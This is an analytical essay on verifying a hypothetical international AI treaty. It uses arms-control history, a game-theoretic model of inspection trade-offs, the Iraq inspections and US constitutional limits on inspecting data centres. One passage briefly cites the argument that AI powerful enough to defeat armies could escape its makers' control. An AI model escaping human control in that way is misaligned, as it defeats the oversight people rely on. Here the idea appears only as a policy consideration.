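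Kennedy offered safeguards against inspectors spying on their way to a site. In April 1963 the American and British ambassadors suggested spreading about 30 inspections over seven years, according to a press report in Papers Past, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Khrushchev regarded more than three inspections as tantamount to spying, and that in July he withdrew even those. The treaty the three governments signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground testing legal. The disagreement over inspection had narrowed the treaty to what each side could check from outside. An AI treaty narrowed in the same way might cover only data centres large enough for satellites to find.

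### Programmes that stayed hidden

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the strongest evidence that a closed state can hide a very large violation. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or possessing such weapons, came into force in March 1975. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) told a US congressional committee that the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its programme at the end of 1971, just before signing the convention. The programme grew to 40 to 50 facilities, some of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested 13 agents for use as weapons.

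Western governments had a warning in 1979, when anthrax killed people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies disagreed about the evidence, according to the State Department's *Intelligence Assessment*. Most saw a high probability of an active weapons programme at a military site in the city, while the State Department thought the accident had involved biological weapons but did not prove current production. The CIA consulted the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who doubted that an accidental release had caused the deaths, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. Meselson and his colleagues could not investigate on site until after the Soviet collapse. In *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), they showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the military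 site, and concluded that the anthrax had escaped from there.

The decisive source was the director of a Soviet laboratory, who defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. Papers released by the National Security Archive show that Soviet officials chose to keep hiding it. American and British leaders and diplomats raised the matter with Moscow as many as fifteen times in 1990 and 1991, without success. President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. In 2014 three Russian military laboratories were still closed to outsiders, and Leitenberg said that nobody could know whether the work there continued.

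The convention had no inspections that might have found any of this. Britain had proposed some, but American and Soviet negotiators removed them, and in 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add them. The case is therefore evidence of how well a closed state can hide from foreign intelligence, but not of how well it could hide from inspectors.

The record also weakens the other half of the Cold War argument, that American openness reassured Moscow. The United States publicly ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. Yet Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed in a secret American programme until he toured the old American sites in December 1991. Leitenberg describes how American agencies encouraged such suspicions after 1969 by using a double agent to tell the Soviets that the programme was secretly continuing.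 He concluded that this had not affected the Soviet decision to cheat. Still, a government that expects deception can remain unconvinced by what it reads in the American press.

The best-known nuclear cases involve smaller programmes. The table gives the approximate time from the start of the hidden work until the public learned of it.

| State | What it hid | Time hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
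| Soviet Union | Biological weapons programme, illegal from 1975 | 17 years | A defector in 1989; official admission in 1992 |
| Iran | Uranium enrichment work, later including a plant at Natanz | 17 years | An exiled opposition group, 2002 |
| Iran | A second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow | 2–3 years | Western intelligence, 2009 |
| Syria | A reactor in the eastern desert | 6 years | Photographs from inside the building, which led Israel to bomb it in 2007 |
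| Libya | A nuclear weapons programme | 20 years | Intelligence on its suppliers and a seized cargo, 2003 |
| Israel | An underground plutonium plant at Dimona | 20 years | A former technician, 1986 |
| South Korea | Plutonium separation in 1982 | 22 years | Its own declaration, 2004 |
| South Korea | Laser enrichment of uranium in 2000 | 4 years | Its own declaration, 2004 |

In Syria, satellites had photographed the reactor building, but analysts could not tell what it was until they saw pictures of the interior. Libya bought most of its equipment abroad, so spies who penetrated its suppliers could follow the goods. This is encouraging for a treaty that tracks chips, at least while a cheating state has to import them. Iran's case shows how much depends on what a state must declare, and when. Iran violated its obligations by failing to report earlier work with uranium, but not by building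 the Natanz plant in secret, because the rules that then applied to it did not require it to report the plant until shortly before nuclear material arrived.

Defectors, exiles and foreign spies, rather than local newspapers, courts or parliaments, exposed all the programmes in the four closed states. This took them at least six years in every case except Fordow. Even two years would be enough for several large AI training runs.

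The two democracies, Israel and South Korea, did not do obviously better. Israel did not violate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it never joined, but it did deceive an ally, the United States. American scientists visited Dimona repeatedly in the 1960s and never found the underground plutonium plant. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician there, exposed it through a British newspaper. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. South Korea separated plutonium under a military dictatorship, but the work then stayed secret through some seventeen years of free elections. The government disclosed it after accepting stronger inspection rules, which suggests that inspections did more than the press to reveal it. The amounts were tiny, however, and a few scientists can keep a laboratory experiment secret more easily than thousands of people can hide an industry.

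The United States had secrets in this field too. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet, in work that had begun a few years earlier. American officials called the work defensive and therefore legal, but some arms-control experts thought it broke the Biological Weapons Convention.

### What the missing cases could change

The list of exposed programmes shows that both open and closed states can hide weapons programmes for decades. It omits programmes that were never discovered, so it cannot show what share of violations each kind of state conceals successfully. The recorded concealment times are also probably too short, since a programme that is still secret has no end date.

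Suppose ten open states and ten closed states break a treaty. As in the earlier example, each open state has five channels and an 83 per cent chance of being detected, while each closed state has two channels and a 51 per cent chance. A list of known violators would then contain about eight open states and five closed ones. It would contain even fewer closed states if they were better at hiding violations.

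The table shows the opposite pattern, with four closed states and two open ones. At the same detection rates, four known closed violators would imply about eight in all, and two known open violators between two and three. Closed states would then have cheated about three times as often. The sample is far too small and hand-picked to support that number, and adding Iraq, whose nuclear programme inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War, would raise it further. But the calculation shows that a long list of closed violators is stronger evidence that closed states cheat more often than it is that they hide cheating better.

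The record may also reflect where people look. American intelligence agencies spend more effort on adversaries than on allies, and governments treat findings about the two differently. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, expressed serious concern about South Korea's experiments but did not refer the country to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran and Syria. A researcher who counted only formal findings of non-compliance would leave South Korea out.

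Statistical studies provide some evidence about who breaks treaties. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, examined governments that had promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict payments for foreign trade. Countries with a strong rule of law kept the promise more often. After she controlled for the rule of law, more democratic countries were, if anything, more likely to break it. Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, studied twentieth-century wars and found that democracies behaved better if they had ratified the relevant treaty, but autocracies did not.

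Both results give some support to Dodge and Hochberg's view that the rule of law makes American promises more binding than Chinese ones, and Simmons's result suggests that courts matter more than elections. But other governments and traders soon notice payment restrictions, and enemies notice most breaches of the laws of war. The studies therefore measure how willing states are to break a treaty when others are likely to find out, which is a poor guide to how they would behave if they expected nobody to find a data centre.

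## A bargaining model of openness, detection and exposure

A government that is considering breaking a treaty has to guess how likely the other parties are to notice, and it can change those odds by letting foreign inspectors in or keeping them out. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models that choice. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals who agreed to arm less could keep the same balance of power and save money. The usual explanation for why they seldom agree is that each expects the other to cheat. Coe and Vaynman find this explanation incomplete, because a state can prove its compliance by letting its rival inspect it.

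Coe and Vaynman's own explanation is the transparency–security trade-off. A state may be unable to show enough to reassure its rival without also showing enough to endanger itself. For example, inspectors who search a military base for banned weapons also learn how to attack the base.

### A deal without inspectors

In the model, two states, A and B, divide something worth 1 in every period, such as influence over a disputed region. B might arm, and A wants to prevent it. Under an AI treaty, arming could mean a secret training run that gives B a much stronger AI model than the treaty allows.

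In each period, A either offers B a share or starts a conflict (war, sanctions, covert action or an arms race), which ends the game. B chooses whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it can spend the period working secretly on its weapon. If B succeeds, it reveals this at once so it can bargain with its new strength. If B fails, A may still notice that it tried.

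Without a deal B tries to arm, and A either tolerates this or starts a conflict. In a deal, A offers B a larger share and B stays unarmed. If A catches B cheating, both go back to what they would have done without a deal. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal without inspectors is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V).

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Value today of 1 received next period | 0.9 |
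| λ | Chance that one period of secret work succeeds | 0.1 |
| k | Cost to B of one period of secret work | 0.05 |
| τ | Chance that A notices secret work that has failed | 0.5 or 0.15 |
| W | What B can expect from a conflict once it has armed | 7 |
| V | What B can expect if the deal collapses before it has armed | 2 |
| S | What both sides together gain from the deal, compared with its collapse | 1 |

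The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. It equals the chance of success times the gain from being armed, discounted because the gain comes a period later, minus the cost of the work. The left-hand side is the most that B can lose by cheating. A could in principle give B the whole benefit of the deal, S, as a reward for complying. B loses that reward if its work succeeds and becomes public, or if the work fails and A notices.

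The example values are invented. With δ at 0.9, the total to divide over all future periods is 1/(1 − δ), or 10. A conflict would leave A with 7 and an unarmed B with 2, so avoiding it saves the remaining 1. B's temptation is 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 − 0.05 = 0.40, and its possible loss is 0.09 + 0.81τ. The deal therefore works if τ is at least 0.38.

Suppose A would notice a failed attempt with a probability of 0.5 per period in an open state and 0.15 in a closed one. If a period is three months, the annual probabilities are 94 and 48 per cent, not far from the 83 and 51 per cent in the earlier example of five channels and two. At these probabilities, only the open state can have a deal without inspectors.

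History gives this part of the model some support. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited large warships without inspections, because the ships took years to build and spies could easily count them. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on the number of missiles that would have required inspections, and the talks failed. After satellites improved, the superpowers reached SALT I without inspectors. It limited launchers, which satellites could see, instead of the missiles themselves.

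### A deal with inspectors

When B admits inspectors, τ rises, but A may also learn things that would help it in a conflict. Let X be what A could expect from a conflict with a B that it has inspected, and V′ what B could expect. More thorough inspection tends to raise X and lower V′. A deal now has to meet two conditions, and the first is the old one with V′ in place of V:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V′).

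B must still have more to lose than to gain from cheating in secret. V′ appears because A might punish B for cheating while A still has the inspectors' information. S is now the benefit of the deal compared with that outcome.

The other condition concerns open betrayal:

1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

The right-hand side is the total available for the two states to divide. On the left, the 1 is the current period, which they have already divided. A could use what it has learned to start a conflict next period, which would be worth δX. B could expel the inspectors and begin arming, which would be worth the remaining terms. If these alternatives add up to more than the total, no division can keep both states in the deal.

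A deal therefore needs enough inspection for A to trust B, but not so much that B can no longer trust A. Suppose that A gains whatever B loses in a conflict through exposure. If each extra 0.1 of detection shifts 0.1 of value from B to A (a slope of 1), a closed state that starts at a detection level of 0.15 can have a deal at any level from 0.41 to 0.71. The minimum is slightly higher than the earlier 0.38 because A, now stronger, has to keep more for itself and has less left to reward B with.

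If each extra 0.1 of detection shifts 0.3 of value (a slope of 3), A needs at least 0.50 but B is safe only up to 0.34, so no deal is possible. The range of possible deals disappears at a slope of about 1.9.

| Detection without inspectors | Slope of exposure | Minimum A needs | Maximum safe for B | Deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Irrelevant | 0.38 | No inspectors needed | Yes |
| 0.15 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.71 | Yes |
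| 0.15 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.34 | No |
| 0.30 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.49 | Yes |

The last row shows how much it could help to have better satellites or spies. If A raises its own detection from 0.15 to 0.30, inspectors have less left to find out, and a deal becomes possible even though exposure is as dangerous as before.

Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspection reveals nothing except compliance, some deal is always possible, however strong the temptation. They assume that B can achieve very little in one period. If the chance of success in the example were 0.3 instead of 0.1, B's temptation would be 1.30 and its greatest possible loss 0.90, so even certain detection would not deter it. An AI treaty would have this problem if inspectors visited once a year and a training run took three months.

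### What openness changes

In the example, a closed state has two disadvantages. Outsiders can detect less there to begin with, so it needs more inspection, and each additional inspection may reveal more that it wants to hide. Coe and Vaynman make the second point by comparing two imaginary states. In one, the press is free and the sites to be inspected belong to civilian firms with no security role. In the other, the government controls the press, and the sites belong to the military, which also helps keep the regime in power. Inspectors in the second state might learn about the economy, corruption or dissent in the army, so that state faces the harsher trade-off.

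A free press leaves inspectors less to reveal about a country's economy or army, but no less about a company's training methods. Exposure therefore depends on which secrets are kept at the inspected site. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that even a visit to certify the amount of computing could reveal the site's security systems. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which opposes a race to build superhuman AI, suggests that states could limit such leaks by keeping the largest training clusters away from computers that run military AI. This would help both open and closed states.

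Democracies have also refused inspections. Between the world wars, Britain resisted them for land and air forces because inspectors would have found its military stocks dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Seeing it would have given France reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against a German attack. The United States worried about what Japan might learn of its defences in the Philippines. Both countries had a free press, yet their rivals did not fully know their weaknesses.

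In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman describe a 1951 CIA estimate of what the United States and the Soviet Union would each learn from inspecting the other. The Soviet Union would "gain heavily" on atomic research, where its intelligence was limited. The United States would learn more about general conditions, such as the economy and the quality of training and equipment, because the Soviet Union was so closed. With AI, the secrets most at risk may similarly be American training methods and the size of China's programme.

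If both states can arm in the model, they may fail to agree on inspections when either one faces too harsh a trade-off between detection and exposure. The open state can therefore lose the treaty because of secrets that the closed state cannot safely reveal. People who argue only about whose secrets would leak can easily overlook this burden.

Equal inspections create another burden for the open state. The closed state in the example needs inspections that raise detection by at least 0.26, from 0.15 to 0.41. If the open state accepts inspections that add the same amount, at a slope of 1, it gives its rival 0.26 of value in a conflict, even though the rival was already confident enough without them. The model allows each state its own level of inspection, but a government might find unequal inspections hard to defend at home.

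Dodge and Hochberg fear that a cheating side would study the complying side while hiding its own systems. In the model, A would refuse such a deal because the first condition could not hold for B. Their fear is more realistic if A overestimates what its inspectors can find.

### Iraq and the UN inspectors

Coe and Vaynman's most detailed case is Iraq between 1990 and 2003. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors from its Special Commission (UNSCOM) to verify that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. American investigators concluded after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. A deal in which Iraq proved this and avoided invasion would have been better for both sides.

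In the model's terms, Iraq's temptation was high because it still had the experts to rebuild its programmes quickly. Outside detection was poor. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years after the war, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected following a family dispute. Only very intrusive inspections could have reassured Washington.

Those inspections would have endangered Saddam personally, because the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but searching them would also have shown how he protected himself. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would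 threaten the regime's internal security.

They had some reason to worry. In *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.*, a *Washington Post* investigation, Gellman (1999) reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's equipment to listen to the Iraqi army. In March 1996 the commission began sending pictures from its remote cameras to Baghdad by radio, through a chain of relay stations. Unknown to UNSCOM, the American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas inside that picked up messages between Iraqi commanders. American officials told Gellman that they had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control, but thought discovery unlikely and the stakes high enough to justify it.

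UNSCOM's leaders did know about another operation, which intercepted the radio communications that Iraqis used to hide things from inspectors. Springer distinguishes the two operations in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, since only the first collected information unrelated to the inspectors' task.

Gellman relied on documents and unnamed officials. Rolf Ekeus, who had led UNSCOM until 1997, doubted the story because Iraqi technicians were always taking the relay stations apart and should have found the antennas. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* (1999), the White House acknowledged gathering intelligence but denied that it had used what it gathered in support of UNSCOM to pursue regime change. The same report relays a claim by Scott Ritter, a former inspector, that a team with nine CIA officials was in Iraq during a failed coup in June 1996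 and might have organised it. The evidence that inspections served as cover for spying is fairly strong, and much stronger than the evidence that they helped a coup. But Saddam's decisions depended more on what he believed about the inspections than on the strength of this evidence.

American officials mostly took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it was hiding weapons. A 2006 CIA review, published by the National Security Archive, faulted analysts for failing to see events from the standpoint of "a paranoid dictatorship".

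Coe and Vaynman go too far when they argue that the trade-off was Iraq's only motive for obstructing inspectors. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) offers another. Iraq had lied about its past programmes, and admitting more would have made the lifting of sanctions less likely, but continued denial kept them in place. The leadership also struggled to control the officials who were meant to carry out its decisions. A state in that position might obstruct inspectors even if they could learn nothing useful for a coup.

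Iraq is also an extreme case, because it had lost a war and the inspections were a condition of peace. China would join an AI treaty by choice and could negotiate the terms of access. But the relay stations are an awkward precedent for any treaty that puts monitoring equipment inside data centres. In March 1999 a UN panel recommended that UNSCOM use UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments. It also wanted future monitoring to be, if anything, more intrusive. Coe and Vaynman agree that a neutral inspectorate could soften the trade-off if both sides trust it to report cheating and to keep rivals' spies out.

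### What the model leaves out

Coe and Vaynman describe detection with a single number, but a chip count exposes far less than a code review, so negotiators can choose checks that expose less for each gain in detection. In the 1980s the United States first proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them at home. The treaty that followed relied on narrower inspections. At one missile plant, inspectors could use a sensor to tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without learning the design of the permitted ones. Similar checks for AI could make exposure less of an obstacle by confirming compliance without revealing the underlying data.

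The model also has no false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest number would not qualitatively change their results, but that frequent ones would make a deal harder to sustain. An honest state with a 5 per cent chance of triggering a false alarm each quarter would more likely than not face a wrongful accusation within three and a half years. Data centres may produce many false alarms, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or serve ordinary customers.

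In the model, each side knows how much the other would lose from exposure. This assumption fits Iraq poorly, because American officials largely did not realize how dangerous inspections looked to Saddam. If they had known, they could have read his refusals more accurately or offered inspections that threatened him less.

The model also leaves out private firms and domestic law. B can open itself to inspection with a single decision, whereas an American president would need companies, and perhaps courts, to cooperate. A company's loss of customers or a trade secret counts in the model only if it changes how the country would fare in a conflict. The model therefore makes inspection look easier for democracies than it would be.

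### If a lead in AI is decisive

Some people expect the most advanced AI to give its owner a decisive advantage over every rival. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) tries to answer the common objection that nobody would keep an agreement not to seek such an advantage. In the model, a larger W represents this advantage. If W rises from 7 to 9, the detection level required for a deal without inspectors rises from 0.38 to 0.60, and the open state, at 0.5, no longer meets it.

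A decisive lead would make openness matter more. The open state could still reach a deal with a few inspectors, since at a slope of 1 any detection level from 0.62 to 0.86 would work. The closed state could no longer reach a deal with inspectors, because A would need a detection level of at least 0.66 and B would be safe only up to 0.51.

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the same assumption makes agreement easier. AI powerful enough to defeat any army could also escape its makers' control, so a race would endanger even the winner. On this view, each state would prefer to hold back if it was reasonably confident that the other would too, and verification could be far from perfect. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, a race 1, cheating alone 2, and being cheated 0. A state should then comply if it thinks the other is more than 11 per cent likely to comply.

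The model can also include the danger of a race. If that danger lowers each side's expected payoff from a conflict by 0.5, the benefit of a deal, S, doubles to 2, and the detection level required without inspectors falls from 0.60 to 0.27, even with W at 9. Whether a decisive lead helps or hurts a treaty therefore depends heavily on how dangerous governments believe a race to be, because a government that expects to control its own AI will focus mainly on the prize.

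When a race would be very dangerous, the threat to resume it can also become less believable. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading AI power and a follower six months behind, in which each side threatens to restart its own programme if the other cheats. If a race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than carry out the threat, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. In Gan's example, the threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly.

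The pause also becomes harder to sustain over time, because computing power keeps growing while both sides hold back, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. In Gan's main example, which assumes a less deadly race, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started when the pause began, 8.6 months if it started a year later and 5.7 months if it started two years later. A shorter warning time requires more monitoring, and after about 19 months the burden of monitoring exceeds the pause's value to either side. Between equal rivals, the pause reaches this limit after about 12 months if a 12-month lead is decisive. If a six-month lead is decisive, the agreement cannot begin. These limits depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the numbers.

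Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses up but not the secrets it exposes. Coe and Vaynman count the exposed secrets but leave out the budget for inspectors, which they regard as negligible next to the cost of arming. In a model that included both effects, the minimum level of inspection would rise as the pause went on, but the maximum that a closed state could safely accept would have no obvious reason to rise.

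## Legal and commercial limits on inspection in democracies

An American president who signed an AI treaty would have to get inspectors into buildings owned by companies such as Amazon and Google, and a treaty cannot override the Constitution. The president would probably also need a new act of Congress, because American courts now hesitate to find powers of great economic importance in old statutes.

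The closest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has allowed international inspectors into private chemical plants since 1997. Congress passed a law implementing it in 1998.

### A request to enter a data centre

Suppose Congress copied the 1998 act for AI, and an international inspectorate chose a declared data centre in Texas for a routine visit. The inspectorate would notify the American national authority, which for chemicals is the State Department. The owner would receive the inspectors' names and the reasons for choosing the site. The government would then have to ask the owner for consent, which the owner could refuse "for any reason or no reason" under the act (*Title 22* of the U.S. Code). The United States can agree on detailed rules for a particular plant with the inspectorate, but under the Code those rules cannot limit the owner's right to refuse.

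If the owner refuses, the government needs a warrant, and the kind of warrant depends on the inspection.

| | Routine inspection | Challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Declared | Any, declared or not |
| Warrant | Administrative | Criminal |
| What the government must show | That the treaty covers the site and the inspectorate chose it properly | Probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law |

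A judge must promptly grant the administrative warrant if the paperwork is in order, and normally hears only the government's side. Inspectors would need the criminal warrant for a hidden site, and it is harder to get. The government must give the judge the accusing state's evidence, and China might not want an American court to see what its spies had found. A satellite image might be enough if it showed cooling for a cluster far above the treaty's limit. If the cluster were near the limit, the image would show only a data centre that might contain ordinary servers.

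Nobody knows how well this would work in a real challenge inspection. The UK government's guide for British firms, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, says that no country has yet requested or received one, although Britain and others have held practice exercises.

Under the U.S. Code, a company that defied an inspection warrant would face a fine of up to $25,000 a day. A court could also order it to comply, and anyone who knowingly obstructed the inspection could go to prison for up to a year. The fine alone would probably not deter a large AI company, because three months of it would come to about $2.3 million, less than 1 per cent of what 10,000 H100s cost in 2025. Democracies can set much higher fines. The European Commission can fine a company up to 1 per cent of its turnover for obstructing a competition inspection, and in 2008 it fined the energy company E.ON €38 million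 over one broken seal.

Once inside, the inspectors would have government escorts. In Britain, a team of two to four chemical weapons inspectors usually travels with two officials and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down, who check the team's equipment against an approved list. The escorts also help the company protect its secrets. Plants that handle chemicals in the middle of the Chemical Weapons Convention's three categories get at least 48 hours' notice. The same notice would do little harm to a chip count, because a company could hardly remove thousands of chips unnoticed in two days. But the company could stop a training run or delete records within minutes.

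The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on managed access at challenge inspections let the host cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers. Computers are usually incidental at a chemical plant, but inspectors would visit a data centre to examine them. An AI treaty would need different rules, perhaps ones that let the host hide screens and the network layout but kept the chips' serial numbers visible. The 1998 US act implementing the convention also bars inspectors from research, personnel and financial data unless the convention requires access. Training logs could easily count as research data, so an AI treaty would have to require access to them explicitly.

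### Searches of businesses

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches, explains much of this procedure. In September 1975 a federal safety inspector asked to see the working areas of Barlow's, a plumbing and electrical firm in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm; the agency had chosen it through its regular selection process. Bill Barlow, who ran the firm, turned the inspector away because he had no warrant. The Supreme Court sided with Barlow, five to three, in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978).

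The same ruling made warrants for such inspections easy to get. The government does not have to suspect a violation, only to show that it chose the business under reasonable standards. The justices expected most owners to consent without a warrant. But the dispute had lasted two years and eight months. An AI company that found an unsettled point of law might delay an inspection longer than a training run takes, unless a judge let the inspectors in while the case continued.

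Some industries get less protection. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed a warrantless police search of a Brooklyn junkyard because it considered junkyards a "closely regulated" business. The police had copied identification numbers from vehicles and parts and found that some were stolen. An inspector checking chips against a register would do much the same. Even for such businesses, the government must have a substantial interest in regulating them, inspections without a warrant must be necessary, and the law must limit the inspections tightly enough to replace a warrant.

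AI companies may not count as a closely regulated industry. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court majority counted only four such industries: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels because it said they posed no clear and significant risk to the public. Advanced AI seems riskier than hotels, but it has no long history of government supervision. That might not disqualify it, since the junkyard rules were also fairly new.

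Supervision of AI is growing. California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to publish or maintain plans for catastrophic risks, and the Illinois bill SB 315 provides for annual independent audits, according to the law firm Akerman. It is hard to predict whether these rules would make AI a closely regulated industry, because judges still disagree about much older trades. The Tenth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, told a lower court to decide whether a Kansas dog kennel was closely regulated.

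A dispute over tracking lobster boats may matter more for AI. Maine requires the boats to carry trackers that report their position at all hours, even when the owner is not fishing. In November 2025 another appeals court upheld the rule because it considered lobster fishing a closely regulated industry. Frank Thompson, a fisherman challenging the rule, asked the Supreme Court in March 2026 to take the case (*Thompson v. Wilson* docket, 2026). If courts also treated AI as closely regulated, the same reasoning could support requiring chips to constantly report their location.

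The Los Angeles ruling also requires that a business be able to put its objections to a neutral official before anyone punishes it for refusing an inspection. Police who fear that a hotel will alter its guest register may guard the register until the hearing. For a data centre, the equivalent might be sealing a server room or preserving its logs while a judge considers the objection.

### Trade secrets and compensation

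For an AI company, the interruption from an inspection would usually cost much less than a leak. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a routine inspection of a plant that handles Schedule 2 chemicals can last up to 96 hours. Stopping a cluster of 10,000 H100s for that long would cost the owner about $1.9 million, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. A leaked training method could cost far more, because a competitor could use it on every later model and the owner could never make it secret again. Even a walk through the building might reveal how a company connects and cools its chips, or how much spare capacity it has.

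The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as such property. The amendment does not bar inspections, but it makes leaks of trade secrets expensive for the government. However, Monsanto had no claim over data that it had submitted knowing the regulator might later disclose them, because it had received a pesticide licence in return. An AI law that warned companies of possible disclosure and made licences conditional on inspection might therefore reduce what the government owed.

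The 1998 act, as codified in the U.S. Code, allows a company that believes inspectors stole its secrets to sue the United States, which cannot claim immunity. If the company produces enough evidence to suggest that an inspector took or disclosed the information without permission, the government must disprove the claim. The court may consider whether the technology appeared elsewhere a reasonable time after the inspection. In AI this would be weak evidence, since competitors often arrive at similar methods independently. But once a company had met the initial test, the government might find it almost impossible to prove that a Chinese laboratory had not learned something from an inspector.

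Inspectors who leak secrets can face up to five years in prison. If a foreign government knowingly helped, the president must impose sanctions on it for at least five years, but can waive them to protect national security. The act, as reproduced on the trade-law website CustomsMobile, also requires an annual report to Congress on companies' costs, suspected industrial espionage and claims of stolen secrets.

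The act also forbids the government from requiring companies to give up constitutional rights in exchange for a contract or another benefit. Without this clause, the Pentagon might try to write consent to inspections into its contracts with AI companies.

### Cloud customers

A company that rents out computing can let inspectors into its building, but the data on the machines often belong to someone else. American courts long held that people lose much of their privacy in information they give to a company, though that rule is weakening. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Chatrie v. United States* that police had conducted a search when they obtained phone-location records from a technology company after a bank robbery, as the law firm WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) explains. The justices left a lower court to decide whether the search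 was reasonable, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026).

*Chatrie* protects individuals' location records. It does not settle whether a company has similar rights in a training run on rented chips, but it gives cloud customers a stronger argument than before. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, also restricts what cloud companies may disclose about their customers' communications. The hotel case adds a protection for the cloud company itself, since a hotel's guest records were the hotel's own property.

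Inspectors who only count chips would avoid most of these legal and commercial limits, which apply mainly when inspectors ask who a customer is or what the customer is running. A treaty could require cloud contracts to warn customers about such checks. That would weaken customers' objections, although some might take their most sensitive work elsewhere.

### Exceptions for national security

The convention allows for search warrant requirements. Its verification annex requires a state facing a challenge inspection to give as much access as its constitution allows, but forbids the state from using the constitution to hide a violation.

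Congress went further in the 1998 act, which lets the president refuse an inspection of any American facility if he decides that the inspection may threaten national security. He does not need a court order to do so. *The Structure of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, in the Denver Journal of International Law & Policy, explains that the convention does not let members opt out of its terms and requires them to accept challenge inspections. The president's power is therefore hard to reconcile with the treaty.

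The act also bans inspectors from sending samples to laboratories outside the United States. This protects companies' formulas, but foreign governments have to trust tests done on American soil. The AI equivalent of a sample might be a copy of a training log or of the data in a chip's memory. Inspectors could examine it in the United States, but they would worry that the host had tampered with the computers they used. Cryptographic methods might eventually reduce this problem.

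The United States secured a still broader exception from nuclear inspections. The Additional Protocol gives the International Atomic Energy Agency more information and wider access, but the American version, in force since 2009, lets the United States exclude activities of direct national security significance, along with related locations and information. The US government alone decides what qualifies. This exclusion did little damage because the Non-Proliferation Treaty already allows the United States to have nuclear weapons. Inspections of American sites were mainly a gesture to show that American industry would accept the same intrusion as its competitors.

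An exception for military work in an AI treaty could leave out the clusters the treaty was meant to limit. AI companies sell models to the armed forces, and one data centre may serve both military and civilian customers. If a small amount of military work were enough to exclude a whole site, a government could exempt almost any cluster. Negotiators could reduce the problem by requiring classified work to be done in separate buildings, or by excluding only the machines that do it.

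### The bioweapons protocol of 2001

Concern about commercial secrets can also stop an inspection system before it begins. From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. In July 2001 the American envoy, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. He said it would not make cheating much easier to detect and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

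*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) attributes the rejection to concern about proprietary information. That concern was real but only part of the explanation. A visitor to a drug company might learn about a valuable microbe or production process, but the government also had secrets of its own, including the CIA's germ bomblets, which the press revealed about six weeks later. It also had a reasonable technical objection. Inspectors had little to count, because the same equipment can produce a vaccine or a weapon and a small amount of a germ can quickly be grown into a large amount. Large clusters of AI chips are easier to check.

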